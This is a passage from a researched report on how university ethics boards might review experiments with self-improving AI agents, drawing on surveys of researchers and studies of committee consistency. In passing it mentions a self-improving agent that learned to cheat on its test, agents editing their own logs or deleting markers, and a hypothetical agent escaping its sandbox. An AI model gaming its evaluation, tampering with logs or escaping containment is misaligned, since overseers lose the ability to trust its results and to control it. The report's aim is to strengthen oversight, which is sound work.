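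Canadian boards have reported a different difficulty, which is applying the national ethics policy to AI. Cappello and colleagues suspected that boards at public universities were struggling with this, and their survey of board chairs, vice-chairs and managers of research ethics offices confirmed it. The finding is only indirectly about technical knowledge, because a chair can understand a model and still not know how a policy that hardly mentions AI applies to it.

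Other evidence comes from what boards ask researchers. *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* (2021), an interview study of scientists who use AI in health research, found that committees concentrated on data privacy. Only two interviewees mentioned a committee requesting information about the AI software. A literature review by Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon, *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (2023), found a similar preoccupation with consent. It also relays a warning that boards may lack the expertise to estimate how likely or how large a harm from AI would be. But a board that doesn't ask about software may consider it outside its remit rather than lack the knowledge to ask.

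Ethics specialists don't necessarily have the technical knowledge that boards lack. *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists* (2024) surveyed American biomedical professionals about their familiarity with synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and with checklists for the ethical and legal side of computing. Familiarity was weak overall, and it differed between self-described AI developers or users and self-described ethicists. The researchers add that it may be unreasonable to expect everyone to know every new tool. The survey did not target board members, so it is better evidence about the pool from which boards recruit than about the boards themselves.

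These studies all concern AI in research on people, mostly patients, and none tested whether a board could judge a sandbox. Committees that can't tell whether a diagnostic algorithm works probably can't tell whether a coding agent is properly contained either, though the two tasks require different knowledge.

### Courses, forms and specialists

Boards and the organisations around them have started to respond with training. Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R) offers American boards an introductory session on terminology, common uses of AI in research and how to review them, as part of its *AI education* programme. PRIM&R says that AI often leaves boards without the knowledge for a thorough review. This may well be true, but PRIM&R sells the course and so has an interest in saying it. In Canada, McKay, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave board members two 45-minute sessions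 on the properties of AI relevant to ethics, the main schools of AI ethics and practical examples.

Ninety minutes of training is not enough to teach anyone to inspect an agent's network access. Longer training on simpler matters can also leave gaps. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, which dealt with ordinary health research, reports that 21.1% of committee members in Nepal did not fully understand their duty to protect confidentiality even after the course. More than a third did not know that committees include members from outside the institution. Members did worse after the course than before it when asked whether studies with minimal risk need approval.

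Some universities have changed what applicants must disclose. *Preliminary Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Research* (2024), from the research ethics board at Carleton University in Ottawa, requires researchers to report any use, development or creation of AI at any stage of a study. The board plans fuller guidance and invites recommendations about standards. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) prompts researchers to explain risks such as bias and hallucinations, but the university states that the form does not change what the board expects of a study. Disclosures like these give a board more information but do not improve its ability to interpret that information.

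Review boards can also bring in an AI specialist, either as a member or as an outside expert. Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include guides to recruiting a specialist and introducing them to the board's work, along with a history of AI and a guide to common misconceptions. According to Harvard Catalyst, these experts can help with biased algorithms, model interpretation, synthetic data and AI-assisted decisions, and can advise the board on its own use of AI. These are sensible priorities for a hospital, but none of them concerns how to contain a self-improving AI.

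### A framework written for patients

*Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) is the most detailed of the new tools. The MRCT Center, a clinical-trials policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs review boards. Their task force included board officials, ethicists, and staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. The framework gives boards seven opening questions, then further ones that depend on whether researchers are developing an AI system, testing it or using it on participants.

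The university group from the invented proposal would stop at the second opening question, which asks whether the research involves human participants. If it does not, the instruction is that board review "is not generally required", which is a correct reading of American rules. A university that wanted its board to review the agent anyway could skip that question and use the rest, with mixed results.

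| What the board needs to judge | Closest question in the framework | What a board would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the base model | What are the system's origins, intended use, limitations and test results? | What can it do outside its intended use, such as finding security flaws? |
| What the agent can reach | How do the researchers secure participants' data? | Which networks, passwords and machines can the agent itself reach? |
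| Isolation | None | Has anyone tried to break out, and what lies behind the first barrier? |
| Stopping the run | How will researchers identify and respond to unexpected or adverse events? | Who can halt the run at night, and can the agent interfere? |
| Release | What information about the system will participants, researchers and the public receive? | What could a stranger do with the agent itself? |

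The row on what the agent can reach shows most clearly how the purpose shaped the questions. The MRCT Center recommends encryption, controlled access and perhaps a secure computing platform, which keep outsiders away from patients' records. Some of the same equipment helps contain an agent, but containment is meant to protect outsiders from the agent, and a server that nobody can break into may still let it connect to the internet.

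The framework is much stronger on systems that change during a study. Boards should find out whether an AI system is "locked" or adaptive, what limits its adaptation, and how researchers will monitor and validate updates. Before the study starts, the board and the researchers should agree on what would trigger a new review or a return to an earlier version. If researchers train the AI during the study, the board should also ask about automatic alerts and layers of human approval.

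This would suit an agent that changes too often for a board to review each change. The board could approve limits in advance and require the group to come back only when the agent crosses one. For example, the board might let the agent alter its file-editing tools freely but require a pause before it changes anything that makes network connections.

The MRCT Center's own triggers would need changing, however. They include changes in the system's performance and in the risk to participants. In a clinical trial, the usual worry is that an algorithm becomes less accurate as its data change, and restoring an earlier version is a good remedy. The agent's performance is supposed to change, and a sudden improvement could be more worrying than a decline, because it might mean that the agent has become much more capable or has learned to cheat on the test, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine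 did. The framework has no question about whether a system could tamper with its own evaluation. Restoring an earlier version also wouldn't undo anything the agent had already done outside the sandbox.

Other tools, such as Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0*, are similar in scope. It gives reviewers prompts for different phases of development and kinds of risk, such as fabricated information and excessive trust in a machine's advice. Eto also served on the MRCT Center's task force and co-wrote the paper from which the framework takes its three stages of development, so the two tools are not independent.

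The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that committees review high-risk AI research in several stages, with a separate evaluation at publication. This would give a board a set time to make any decision on release that it had postponed, if its rules let it consider release.

Adding the missing questions to a form would be quick, but judging the answers is harder, and existing guidance offers little help with that even on the subjects it covers. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025), a proposal for training committee members, notes that the European Union's ethics appraisal scheme lists concerns about AI without explaining how to evaluate applicants' responses. If the university group answers that its agent runs in a container with a firewall and a list of approved addresses, a committee member still has to know whether one of those addresses leads to a package server with a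 route to the open internet.

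## What computing researchers say about ethics review

A board that can't inspect an agent's network access has to rely on what applicants tell it, so review will work badly if researchers resent it or treat it as a formality. There seems to be no published survey on whether researchers think a university board should approve experiments with self-improving agents. The nearest evidence comes from machine learning researchers, who have answered questions about milder forms of oversight, and from computer security researchers, who have submitted unfamiliar technical work to review boards for years.

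### An hour's discussion before publication

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues report a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They asked respondents how far they agreed, taking into account costs such as researchers' time, with the statement "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review."

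The questionnaire defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing when work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to publish parts of the research.

Of the 373 people who answered this question, 76 (20%) strongly agreed, 147 (39%) somewhat agreed, 72 (19%) somewhat disagreed, 54 (14%) strongly disagreed and 24 (6%) did not know. The paper's abstract describes those who agreed as a strong majority, which is generous because two-thirds of them agreed only somewhat. The scale also had no neutral option, so people without a firm view had to lean one way or answer that they didn't know.

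They were also agreeing to much less than a review board. A meeting among the authors would satisfy the definition, even with no outsiders and nobody who could overrule them. The meeting would also take place after the experiment, so in the invented proposal it might persuade the group not to release the finished agent, but it could do nothing about an agent that got out on day nine. A researcher could easily support this kind of review and still object to asking a university committee for permission to start.

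The answers about openness are more directly relevant to release. When Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked which parts of a study researchers should share, 84% said that a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Code fell in between, with an average answer between "researchers are encouraged to share" and "researchers need a very strong reason not to share". A run of a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine produces mostly code, so a board that asked a group to withhold it would be going against a common expectation, though one that most researchers in 2019 did not treat as absolute.

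Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how far they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74, while national governments and militaries scored lower. This suggests that researchers might accept a reviewing body run by scientists more readily than one run by a government. The survey did not cover university boards, which fit neither description, and it is hard to guess how they would have scored.

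People who knew more about AI safety research, or who wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. As with Field's survey, this correlation does not show that learning about safety changes people's views.

The sample leans towards junior academics. About 80% of respondents worked in academia and 33% were PhD students, compared with 68% and 20% of a random sample of non-respondents. This makes the survey a better guide to opinion in university departments than in company laboratories. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues saw no worrying level of response bias, but they could compare only facts available online, such as career stage and citations, so they could not tell whether the 83% who did not respond cared less about ethics.

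The survey's date matters more. In 2019, OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and NeurIPS had not yet asked authors to write about the possible effects of their work. Most respondents were therefore judging an idea they had never experienced in practice.

### Later surveys asked about other things

Nobody seems to have repeated the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, but the survey focused mostly on the timing of AI progress, its effects and AI safety. Most of its questions came from earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022, which helps track changes in forecasts but not in views on ethics review.

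*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer because it reports AI researchers' views on regulation and developers' responsibilities, but only for AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that feel or perceive something. On a scale from −2 to 2, the roughly 250 researchers who answered each question averaged 0.79 on whether developers should adopt safeguards now. They averaged a nearly neutral −0.09 on whether governments should pass regulation now, and −1.17 on whether governments should never regulate.

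These researchers were more enthusiastic about precautions that developers take themselves than about rules from outside. The 2019 question also described a voluntary precaution, since the authors would hold the discussion themselves. The transparency measures that Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured are also easier to accept than a committee that can refuse approval. These findings don't show that researchers would oppose such a committee, since they may never have been asked about one.

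It is impossible to say whether support for ethics review has risen or fallen since 2019. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a review of how AI researchers use surveys, found only one paper that reported several rounds of the same survey, and concluded that existing surveys lack continuity and are hard to compare. Twenty of the papers it examined mentioned neither ethics committee approval nor participants' consent, though the researchers may have obtained both without reporting it.

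### Security researchers and their boards

Computer security researchers look for weaknesses in systems, sometimes by probing networks that other people are using. As with the agent proposal, the people most likely to be harmed are bystanders who never agreed to take part in a study. Security researchers' dealings with review boards are therefore probably the best available evidence of how a university AI group would work with one.

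Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed 24 security and privacy researchers, from PhD students to senior professors, for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). Some had served on conference ethics committees, which examine submitted papers that reviewers have flagged on ethical grounds. The team recruited participants through its professional network and from lists of conference reviewers. Interviewees worked in the United States, Japan and four European countries, and the interviews averaged 48 minutes.

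The interviewees cited review boards more often than any other reason for considering ethics during a project, but they rarely said a board had made them think deeply about it. They said most boards lack the expertise to advise on technical designs and usually don't examine technical studies in detail. Some still found boards useful. One said a board had asked for things the team hadn't thought of, and others were glad to share responsibility for protecting participants.

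A board without expertise depends on the applicant's honesty. One interviewee said that authors have to explain to the board why it might need to care, but had seen researchers do the opposite and supply as little information as possible to get an easy approval. The group in the invented proposal could do this without lying, by calling its agent isolated and leaving out the details.

The interviewees did not think approval settled whether a study was ethical. One pointed out that approval shows compliance with the Common Rule, but that the security community might still consider the work unethical. In the best-known example, a board classified an experiment on the developers of the Linux operating system as not involving human subjects.

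Interviewees also complained about delay, and one described three-month waits for a reply. Such waits would be a particular problem for agent experiments, because a more capable open-weight model might replace the one in the application before a board approved the study.

Many of these complaints come from people with a grievance, such as a three-month wait for a form, that gives them a motive to call the committee ignorant. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did not test any board's knowledge. But board members and office staff in Tanzania, who had no such motive, said much the same about their own grasp of AI.

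Several of the researchers interviewed had dropped projects because they could find no acceptable way to do them. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but saw no ethical way to do so on a university network. Another interviewee changed a study that scanned the internet because even a standard scan might crash old equipment. The Common Rule's approval criteria would not have required either decision.

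Most interviewees had no formal training in ethics and had learned this caution from supervisors, colleagues and experience. Many relied on instinct. An experienced group may therefore anticipate dangers that its board would miss, while a new group has nobody to learn from. The interviewees may also be more cautious than the field as a whole, because they had all agreed to talk about ethics for most of an hour.

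### Wanting a board and trusting one

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Security Research*, surveyed 248 people in computer security, about 92% of them in China. Half were professors or lecturers, a quarter were students, and most of the rest worked for security companies. Only 16.1% (about 40 people) said that their institution had a review board of any kind, and 6.0% (about 15) said that their board could guide security research.

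Without boards, respondents mostly relied on their own judgment. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked how they identified ethically sensitive parts of a project, 53.6% cited individual judgment and 21.4% cited an outside body such as a review board. Almost 40% had been unsure whether a project carried ethical risks. Reviewers had challenged the ethics of 43 respondents' work, and three of those respondents still did not know how they could have improved the experiment.

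When asked to recommend changes, they called above all for institutions to set up professional review boards and to require review of any project that might raise ethical problems. This is much stronger support than the 2019 survey found, because they were backing an actual committee and compulsory review. Most of them had never submitted anything to a board.

Compared with the Chinese respondents, the American and European interviewees had more experience of ethics boards and less confidence in them. This doesn't necessarily mean that experience lowers confidence, because the two studies asked different questions of people in different countries. Both groups wanted help with ethical decisions, and people in both doubted that their boards could provide it for technical work. About 15 Chinese respondents had boards that could guide security research, a minority even among those who had a board.

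Machine learning researchers who say they favour ethics review might mean review by people who understand agents. Their university could easily misread this as support for having its existing medical or social research board review agent experiments.

### Review by the researchers' own field

Many of the 24 security researchers wanted a body for their whole field that could answer questions from the design stage onwards. Some suggested it could approve study designs in advance. One interviewee thought that everybody would agree such a body would help, but that nobody knew how to start one or persuade people to spend time on it.

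*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 researchers about what they want from the existing ethics procedures at the four leading security conferences. The team chose interviewees more systematically than Sri Ramulu and colleagues had. Ten were senior figures, most of whom had chaired a conference's programme or ethics committee. Some had made important changes to the ethics procedures while in charge, and others had left them alone. To find ten junior researchers, the team sorted the conferences' 2025 papers by field, drew one at random from each and invited an author who was still a doctoral student, trying further papers when people did not reply. Seven of the 20 interviewees had received ethics training.

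The interviewees described four purposes for ethics procedures: preventing harm to the outside world, building awareness and common norms among researchers, guiding individual authors and reviewers, and protecting the field's reputation. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned goals concerning the research community. The other two mentioned only avoiding harm and legal liability, and both thought the procedures had already achieved their aims.

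Someone who sees review mainly as education will judge it by what researchers learn. The proposals for agents aim mainly to prevent harm, and a board could prevent plenty of it by refusing a dangerous run, even if nobody learned much from the refusal. The emphasis on education may partly reflect the limits of conference review, since a conference committee sees a paper only after any harm from the experiment has happened.

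Interviewees often complained about inconsistency. Half remarked that the same conference changes its guidelines from year to year, and one had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one leading conference and accepted at another. One remembered case can't establish how often this happens, but it helps explain why interviewees rated the idea of a single ethics committee for all four conferences an average of 4.00 on a five-point scale. Several still doubted that it could work, because the conferences have separate managements and tight timetables.

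Adding outside ethics experts to the committees scored higher, at 4.60, the same as educational material for particular research methods. Interviewees had in mind philosophers, sociologists and perhaps lawyers, but worried that they would lack technical knowledge and use different terminology. Two interviewees mentioned that the USENIX Security conference had paired philosophers with technical members for joint reviews in 2025, which reportedly worked well.

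Hantke and colleagues told the 20 people who gave these scores to ignore feasibility, so the scores are weak evidence of what researchers would accept once they had to staff the committees. A university should also be careful about copying the recommendation, because a security conference has hundreds of technical reviewers and few ethicists, while a university board is more likely to have an ethicist and nobody who tests sandboxes. The idea of pairing the two kinds of expert transfers better, though a university would need to recruit technical experts rather than ethicists.

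One senior interviewee said that review boards "are necessary, but not sufficient", and others mentioned that boards lack technical expertise and differ between countries and institutions. But two senior interviewees thought authors should send their review board documents to the conference along with the paper, because this might save the conference's own committee some questions.

### Rules that invite copying

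Several interviewees warned Hantke and colleagues that too many rules would produce mere compliance. Their main example was USENIX Security's decision to require an ethics section in every paper from 2025. More than half said writing such sections helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought more about ethics for that conference than for any other. But a programme chair said almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement, mostly because the organisers rejected papers over formal mistakes.

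Another senior researcher compared strict enforcement with complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weak ones. Two junior interviewees admitted to similar shortcuts, such as copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. People don't usually volunteer that they have cut corners on ethics, so even two admissions out of 20 are worth taking seriously, though we can't infer from them how common the practice is.

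If every AI group had to fill in a long form about containment, a group whose program only sorts images would have nothing to say and would probably learn to paste in standard paragraphs. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping an ethics section in all papers, with a few questions that let authors certify that a longer discussion is unnecessary. For agent experiments, a board could similarly ask whether the system can run its own code or reach a network before requesting more information. The board would then have to trust the answers or check a sample of them.

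### From opinions to behaviour

Researchers may not use the ethics advice they say they want. Three of the junior interviewees wished they could consult a conference ethics committee about early-stage ideas, while at least four senior ones thought the committees had no capacity for it. Two senior interviewees said that a service for authors with ethical questions about their papers had closed after attracting little interest. They suspected that the authors who most needed advice had not noticed that their work raised an ethical question. The agent group would likewise not consult a voluntary service if everyone in the group believed that the sandbox was sound.

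Security researchers may also not be representative of machine learning researchers, because they are trained to expect attacks on systems and their field has argued about ethics for well over a decade. Machine learning researchers whose experiments have no human subjects may never have dealt with an ethics board, so they could be more open to review than security researchers, or more impatient with it.

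In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, that were rejected or withdrawn after a reviewer flagged them on ethical grounds. They found later public versions of 446 of these papers. In 83% of them, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer had objected to, although many had reworded the paper.

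This does not contradict the 2019 survey. The two studies mostly covered different people, some of the objections may have been mistaken, and a finished experiment is expensive to repeat. The study also misses anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. But it shows that majority support for ethical discussion is a poor guide to what happens when the discussion goes against a particular paper.

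Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 cases. In most of them, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so an author could easily dismiss it as one person's opinion. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still change their scores, and some of these concessions were missing from the later version. The team invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. None of the three described peer review as a reason to do different research. One said that reviews serve mostly to filter out papers, another called the process editorial, and the third compared it to a coin flip.

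Three people are too few to represent the field, and the 22 who did not take part may have had better or worse experiences. All three were describing review that came after the work was done. A university board that followed the Common Rule's procedures would review the experiment and any later changes in advance, so researchers would find it harder to drop a concession they had made to win approval.

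## Experiments that gave several committees the same proposal

An author whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed compared peer review to a coin flip. Researchers can check complaints like this by giving the same proposal to several committees that don't know one another's verdicts. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from the committees or from how each meeting happened to go.

Most of these experiments used proposals for medical, psychological or animal research. In two others, pairs of machine learning committees judged the same conference papers. None involved a proposal for an AI agent.

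### Agreement by chance

Two boards can agree on a large share of proposals by chance. Suppose each board approves 90% of proposals but chooses which ones by drawing lots separately. Out of 100 proposals, they will both approve about 81 (90% of 90%) and both refuse about one (10% of 10%), so they will agree on about 82%.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

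A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. For these two boards, 82% agreement is a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 86%, kappa would be 0.04 divided by 0.18, or about 0.22, which is 22% of the way from chance to full agreement. Each board would still refuse ten proposals, but they would have only three refusals in common.

Two boards could score a kappa of 0 without deciding at random, if both reviewed carefully but one considered only consent forms and the other only firewalls. Kappa is also unstable when refusals are rare. If the boards in the example agreed on five refusals instead of three, kappa would double to 0.44.

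American committees that review animal experiments did badly on this kind of test. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) compared two committees' decisions on each of 150 protocols and found them statistically unrelated. The second committees tended to be harsher, but according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a short report on the study, this did not fully explain the result. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, an opinion article, adds that the first committees were judging work at their own institutions and had approved almost everything. This would make a kappa (agreement beyond chance) near 0 hard to avoid, because the second committees would have had hardly any refusals to agree with.

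Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) compared three British committees' independent reviews of the same 18 applications for research on people. The committees agreed on 11 applications and differed on seven, which gave a kappa of 0.286. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval runs from slightly below 0 to 0.73, so the committees may have done no better than chance or may have agreed rather well. The researchers also chose the applications deliberately, not at random, so the rate of disagreement may be different in a committee's ordinary caseload.

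### Protocols with known flaws

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that two boards were right. To test accuracy, an experimenter needs to know what is wrong with a proposal before the boards see it. In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz tested boards with protocols they knew were flawed. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a collection of research summaries, they sent three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

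Goldman and Katz report in their abstract that most of the boards did not approve the protocols but gave different reasons. According to the National Academies, however, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Both accounts could be right, because a board can accept a study's design and still hold up the application over its consent form. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but identified different deficiencies in them.

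A board's reasons matter because researchers treat its objections as a list of things to fix. Suppose the invented agent proposal has three flaws: the test machine holds a password for the university network, the agent can edit its own logs, and one of the approved addresses leads to a server with a route to the open internet. Three boards each find a different flaw and send the application back. A count of verdicts would show perfect agreement, but each university's group could fix the one flaw its board had named, win approval and start the run with the other two still in place.

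Goldman and Katz used only three protocols, and their experiment is more than 40 years old. The boards had also agreed to document their judgments for a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The chair of one participating board challenged the conclusions in print, disputing that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent and that scientific design was part of their job. A decade later, a committee of the American Psychological Association was split on the question of scientific design, as its members explain in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993). Some thought boards should examine the technical side of a study, and others thought researchers should settle it before applying.

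Boards with the same knowledge can therefore reach different verdicts because they understand their role differently. If a board reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment left design to the scientists, it might not ask whether the agent could delete the markers, even if one of its members knew this was possible.

### Many committees, many objections

British experiments show in more detail how committees' reasons vary. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research committees in England, sometimes sends a real application to many committees and compares their minutes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two of these exercises.

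In one exercise, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information before approving, and six gave an unfavourable one. Of the 130 separate themes in their minutes, only eight came up in the minutes of at least half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees refused the trial when others with similar concerns asked for changes.

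In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who sleep alongside their parents. Fifteen gave provisional opinions and five gave unfavourable ones. Nineteen of the 20 commented on how parents would use the box, the obvious danger. Their other comments varied more, and 73 of the 87 themes came up in fewer than half the committees.

The committees in both exercises knew that their decision would have no effect, and they couldn't question the researchers. Some seem to have overcompensated, while others said surprisingly little. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided both limitations by submitting one application to 12 committees whose members did not know that others were reviewing it, and by answering each committee's questions.

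Their trial would compare stopping milk feeds with continuing them, both common practices, in premature babies who need a blood transfusion. It would enroll babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial. Three refused, all because of the opt-out, which one of them called "recruitment without consent". One of the nine also initially considered the opt-out unethical but accepted it after the researchers supplied more data.

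Six of the 12 committees had expertise in research involving children. Five of these approved the trial and one refused, while the other six split four to two. The numbers are too small to show whether expertise made the committees agree more, but it didn't remove the disagreement. The committees disagreed about principle, and two boards that understood an AI agent equally well could also disagree about whether its creators should be free to publish it.

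These verdicts can't give a useful kappa, because kappa measures whether committees pick out the same proposals from a set, and there was only one proposal. The committees were also volunteers. Of the 88 that the Health Research Authority approached, 61 declined, and those willing to have their consistency checked may be better run than the rest.

Gale and colleagues advise researchers who are refused after a clear written defence to resubmit to another committee, which British guidance allows. A researcher who tried two of these 12 committees at random would be refused by both only once in 22 attempts (3/12 × 2/11), provided that the second committee ignored the first one's refusal. Resubmitting may do little harm when the first committee was overcautious, but for a dangerous agent experiment, the most lenient committee would set the standard for everyone. An American group can't usually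 choose its committee, but a project shared among several universities might be able to choose where to run the agent.

Trace and Kolstoe also analysed the minutes from Gale's trial and gave each committee in all three exercises a consistency score, which is the share of its themes that at least half the committees also raised. The average scores were 0.23 for the herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. Only one of the 47 scores was above 0.5.

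Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee whose score differs greatly from the others' may need training or mentoring. That could be sensible for routine medical research, where an unusual objection is often about wording in an information sheet, but it would be risky for agent experiments. If a board had a member who builds agents and saw that an agent could delete the markers, the board would lose points for raising a problem the other boards had missed.

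*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem* (2007) compares 54 letters about 18 applications, apparently the same ones that Angell and colleagues studied. Committees raised problems with informed consent most often, followed by scientific design and then the care and protection of participants. They raised considerations about the wider community least often. An agent experiment without human subjects raises no question of consent, so a board would have to rely mostly on concerns it has less practice raising.

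### Values and uncertainty

Differences in local rules can't explain all of this variation. In an experiment reported in 1985, Ceci, Peters and Plotkin sent university boards proposals that varied in political sensitivity. According to Rosnow and colleagues, who include Ceci, one university often approved a proposal without amendments when another in the same city amended or rejected the identical proposal. The two boards work under the same state law and the proposals have the same topic, so neither factor can explain the different decisions. "Often" is vague, though, and the comparison doesn't show which board was right.

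Rosnow and colleagues suspect that members' own values influence their decisions. They cite a 1991 study in which Kimmel asked psychologists to weigh the costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who put more weight on costs were mostly women, had recently finished doctorates in fields such as counselling, and worked in jobs that provide services. Those who put more weight on benefits were mostly men, had held doctorates in basic research fields for longer, and worked in research. Because these characteristics went together, it is hard to tell which mattered. Kimmel also questioned the psychologists individually, and they might have moderated their views in a committee.

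If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a university could influence its board's decisions about them by choosing whom to appoint. A board of people who build agents might see more benefit in the invented proposal than a board of people who defend the university's network, even if both agreed on what the agent could access.

In *Uncertainty about effects is a key factor influencing institutional review boards' approval* (2014), Wao, Mhaskar and colleagues surveyed 208 board members from 42 institutions. Each member read descriptions of invented clinical studies in which the researchers had randomly varied seven features. Members said how far they would approve each study and explained in their own words what had influenced them.

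Uncertainty about a treatment's benefits and harms was among the factors members cited most. The members most and least inclined to approve differed in how often they cited it, with an odds ratio of 3.5 (95% interval 1.3–9.8), where 1 would mean no difference. When the researchers adjusted for each person having judged several studies, the ratio rose to 8.9, but the interval widened to 0.93–85.4. Because this interval includes 1, the result is less certain than the title suggests.

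These ratios also come from the reasons people gave, not from the random changes to the studies. People may decide first and then cite uncertainty to explain their decision. Since members answered alone, the survey can't show how a meeting would have changed their minds.

The finding still matters for agents because uncertainty can count for or against a study. In medicine, not knowing which of two treatments is better is a good reason to run a trial, while not knowing how harmful a new drug might be is a reason to hesitate. One board might think an experiment with a self-improving agent is worth running because nobody knows what the agent will be able to do by day 14, and another might refuse it for the same reason.

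### Two committees of machine learning experts

Boards might agree more if their members understood the technology. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice tested how far such people agree, though they were judging submitted papers rather than the risks of research. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the submissions.

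The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They formed a separate pair of committees for each duplicated paper and did not tell the reviewers that a second committee existed. They also recorded which papers each committee's reviewers flagged for ethics review.

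| | Decisions, 2014 | Decisions, 2021 | Ethics flags, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 | 882 |
| Accepted (or flagged) by both committees | 22 | 99 | 3 |
| Accepted (or flagged) by only one | 43 | 203 | 39 |
| Accepted (or flagged) by neither | 101 | 580 | 840 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

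The kappas, and the chance figures for 2014 and for the flags, are calculated from the published counts. (Cortes and Lawrence give the 2014 disagreement as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%. Beygelzimer and colleagues use a rounded acceptance rate for 2014, which puts chance disagreement at 37.5%.)

In both years, agreement between the committees was about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. One committee rejected roughly half the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 figure may slightly overstate agreement, because 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews were counted as agreed rejections. Excluding them lowers kappa to about 0.31.

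Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted verdicts as consistent if a committee had marked its decision as one that could go either way. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous. A unanimous vote by a university board is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because another board might unanimously reach the opposite verdict.

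The 2021 chairs later showed the people in charge of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. An ethics board reviewing an application for research on AI agents could similarly miss a password on the test machine.

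Cortes and Lawrence trace much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They model a reviewer's score for a paper as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's particular opinion of the paper

An analysis of about 6,000 review scores from 2014 estimates a variance of 1.28 for the paper quality that reviewers agree on, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for their individual opinions. After correcting for leniency, about half the variation in scores reflects opinions that other reviewers of the same paper don't share. Simulations in the same analysis suggest that more reviewers per paper would make decisions more consistent, with diminishing returns.

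The model treats whatever reviewers have in common as the paper's objective quality, but reviewers can also share a prejudice or a blind spot. Adding members to a review board would average out their individual quirks, but it would not correct a gap they all shared, such as not knowing how a sandbox fails.

The experiments are a poor guide to how often experts would agree about risk. Conference reviewers judge novelty and importance, on which people can reasonably differ, and NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so many decent papers compete for places. An ethics board has no quota, and some of its questions about containment have definite answers, such as whether the agent can write to its own logs. Security experts might therefore agree more about a sandbox than machine learning experts do about a paper, but less about whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

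### Which papers needed ethics review

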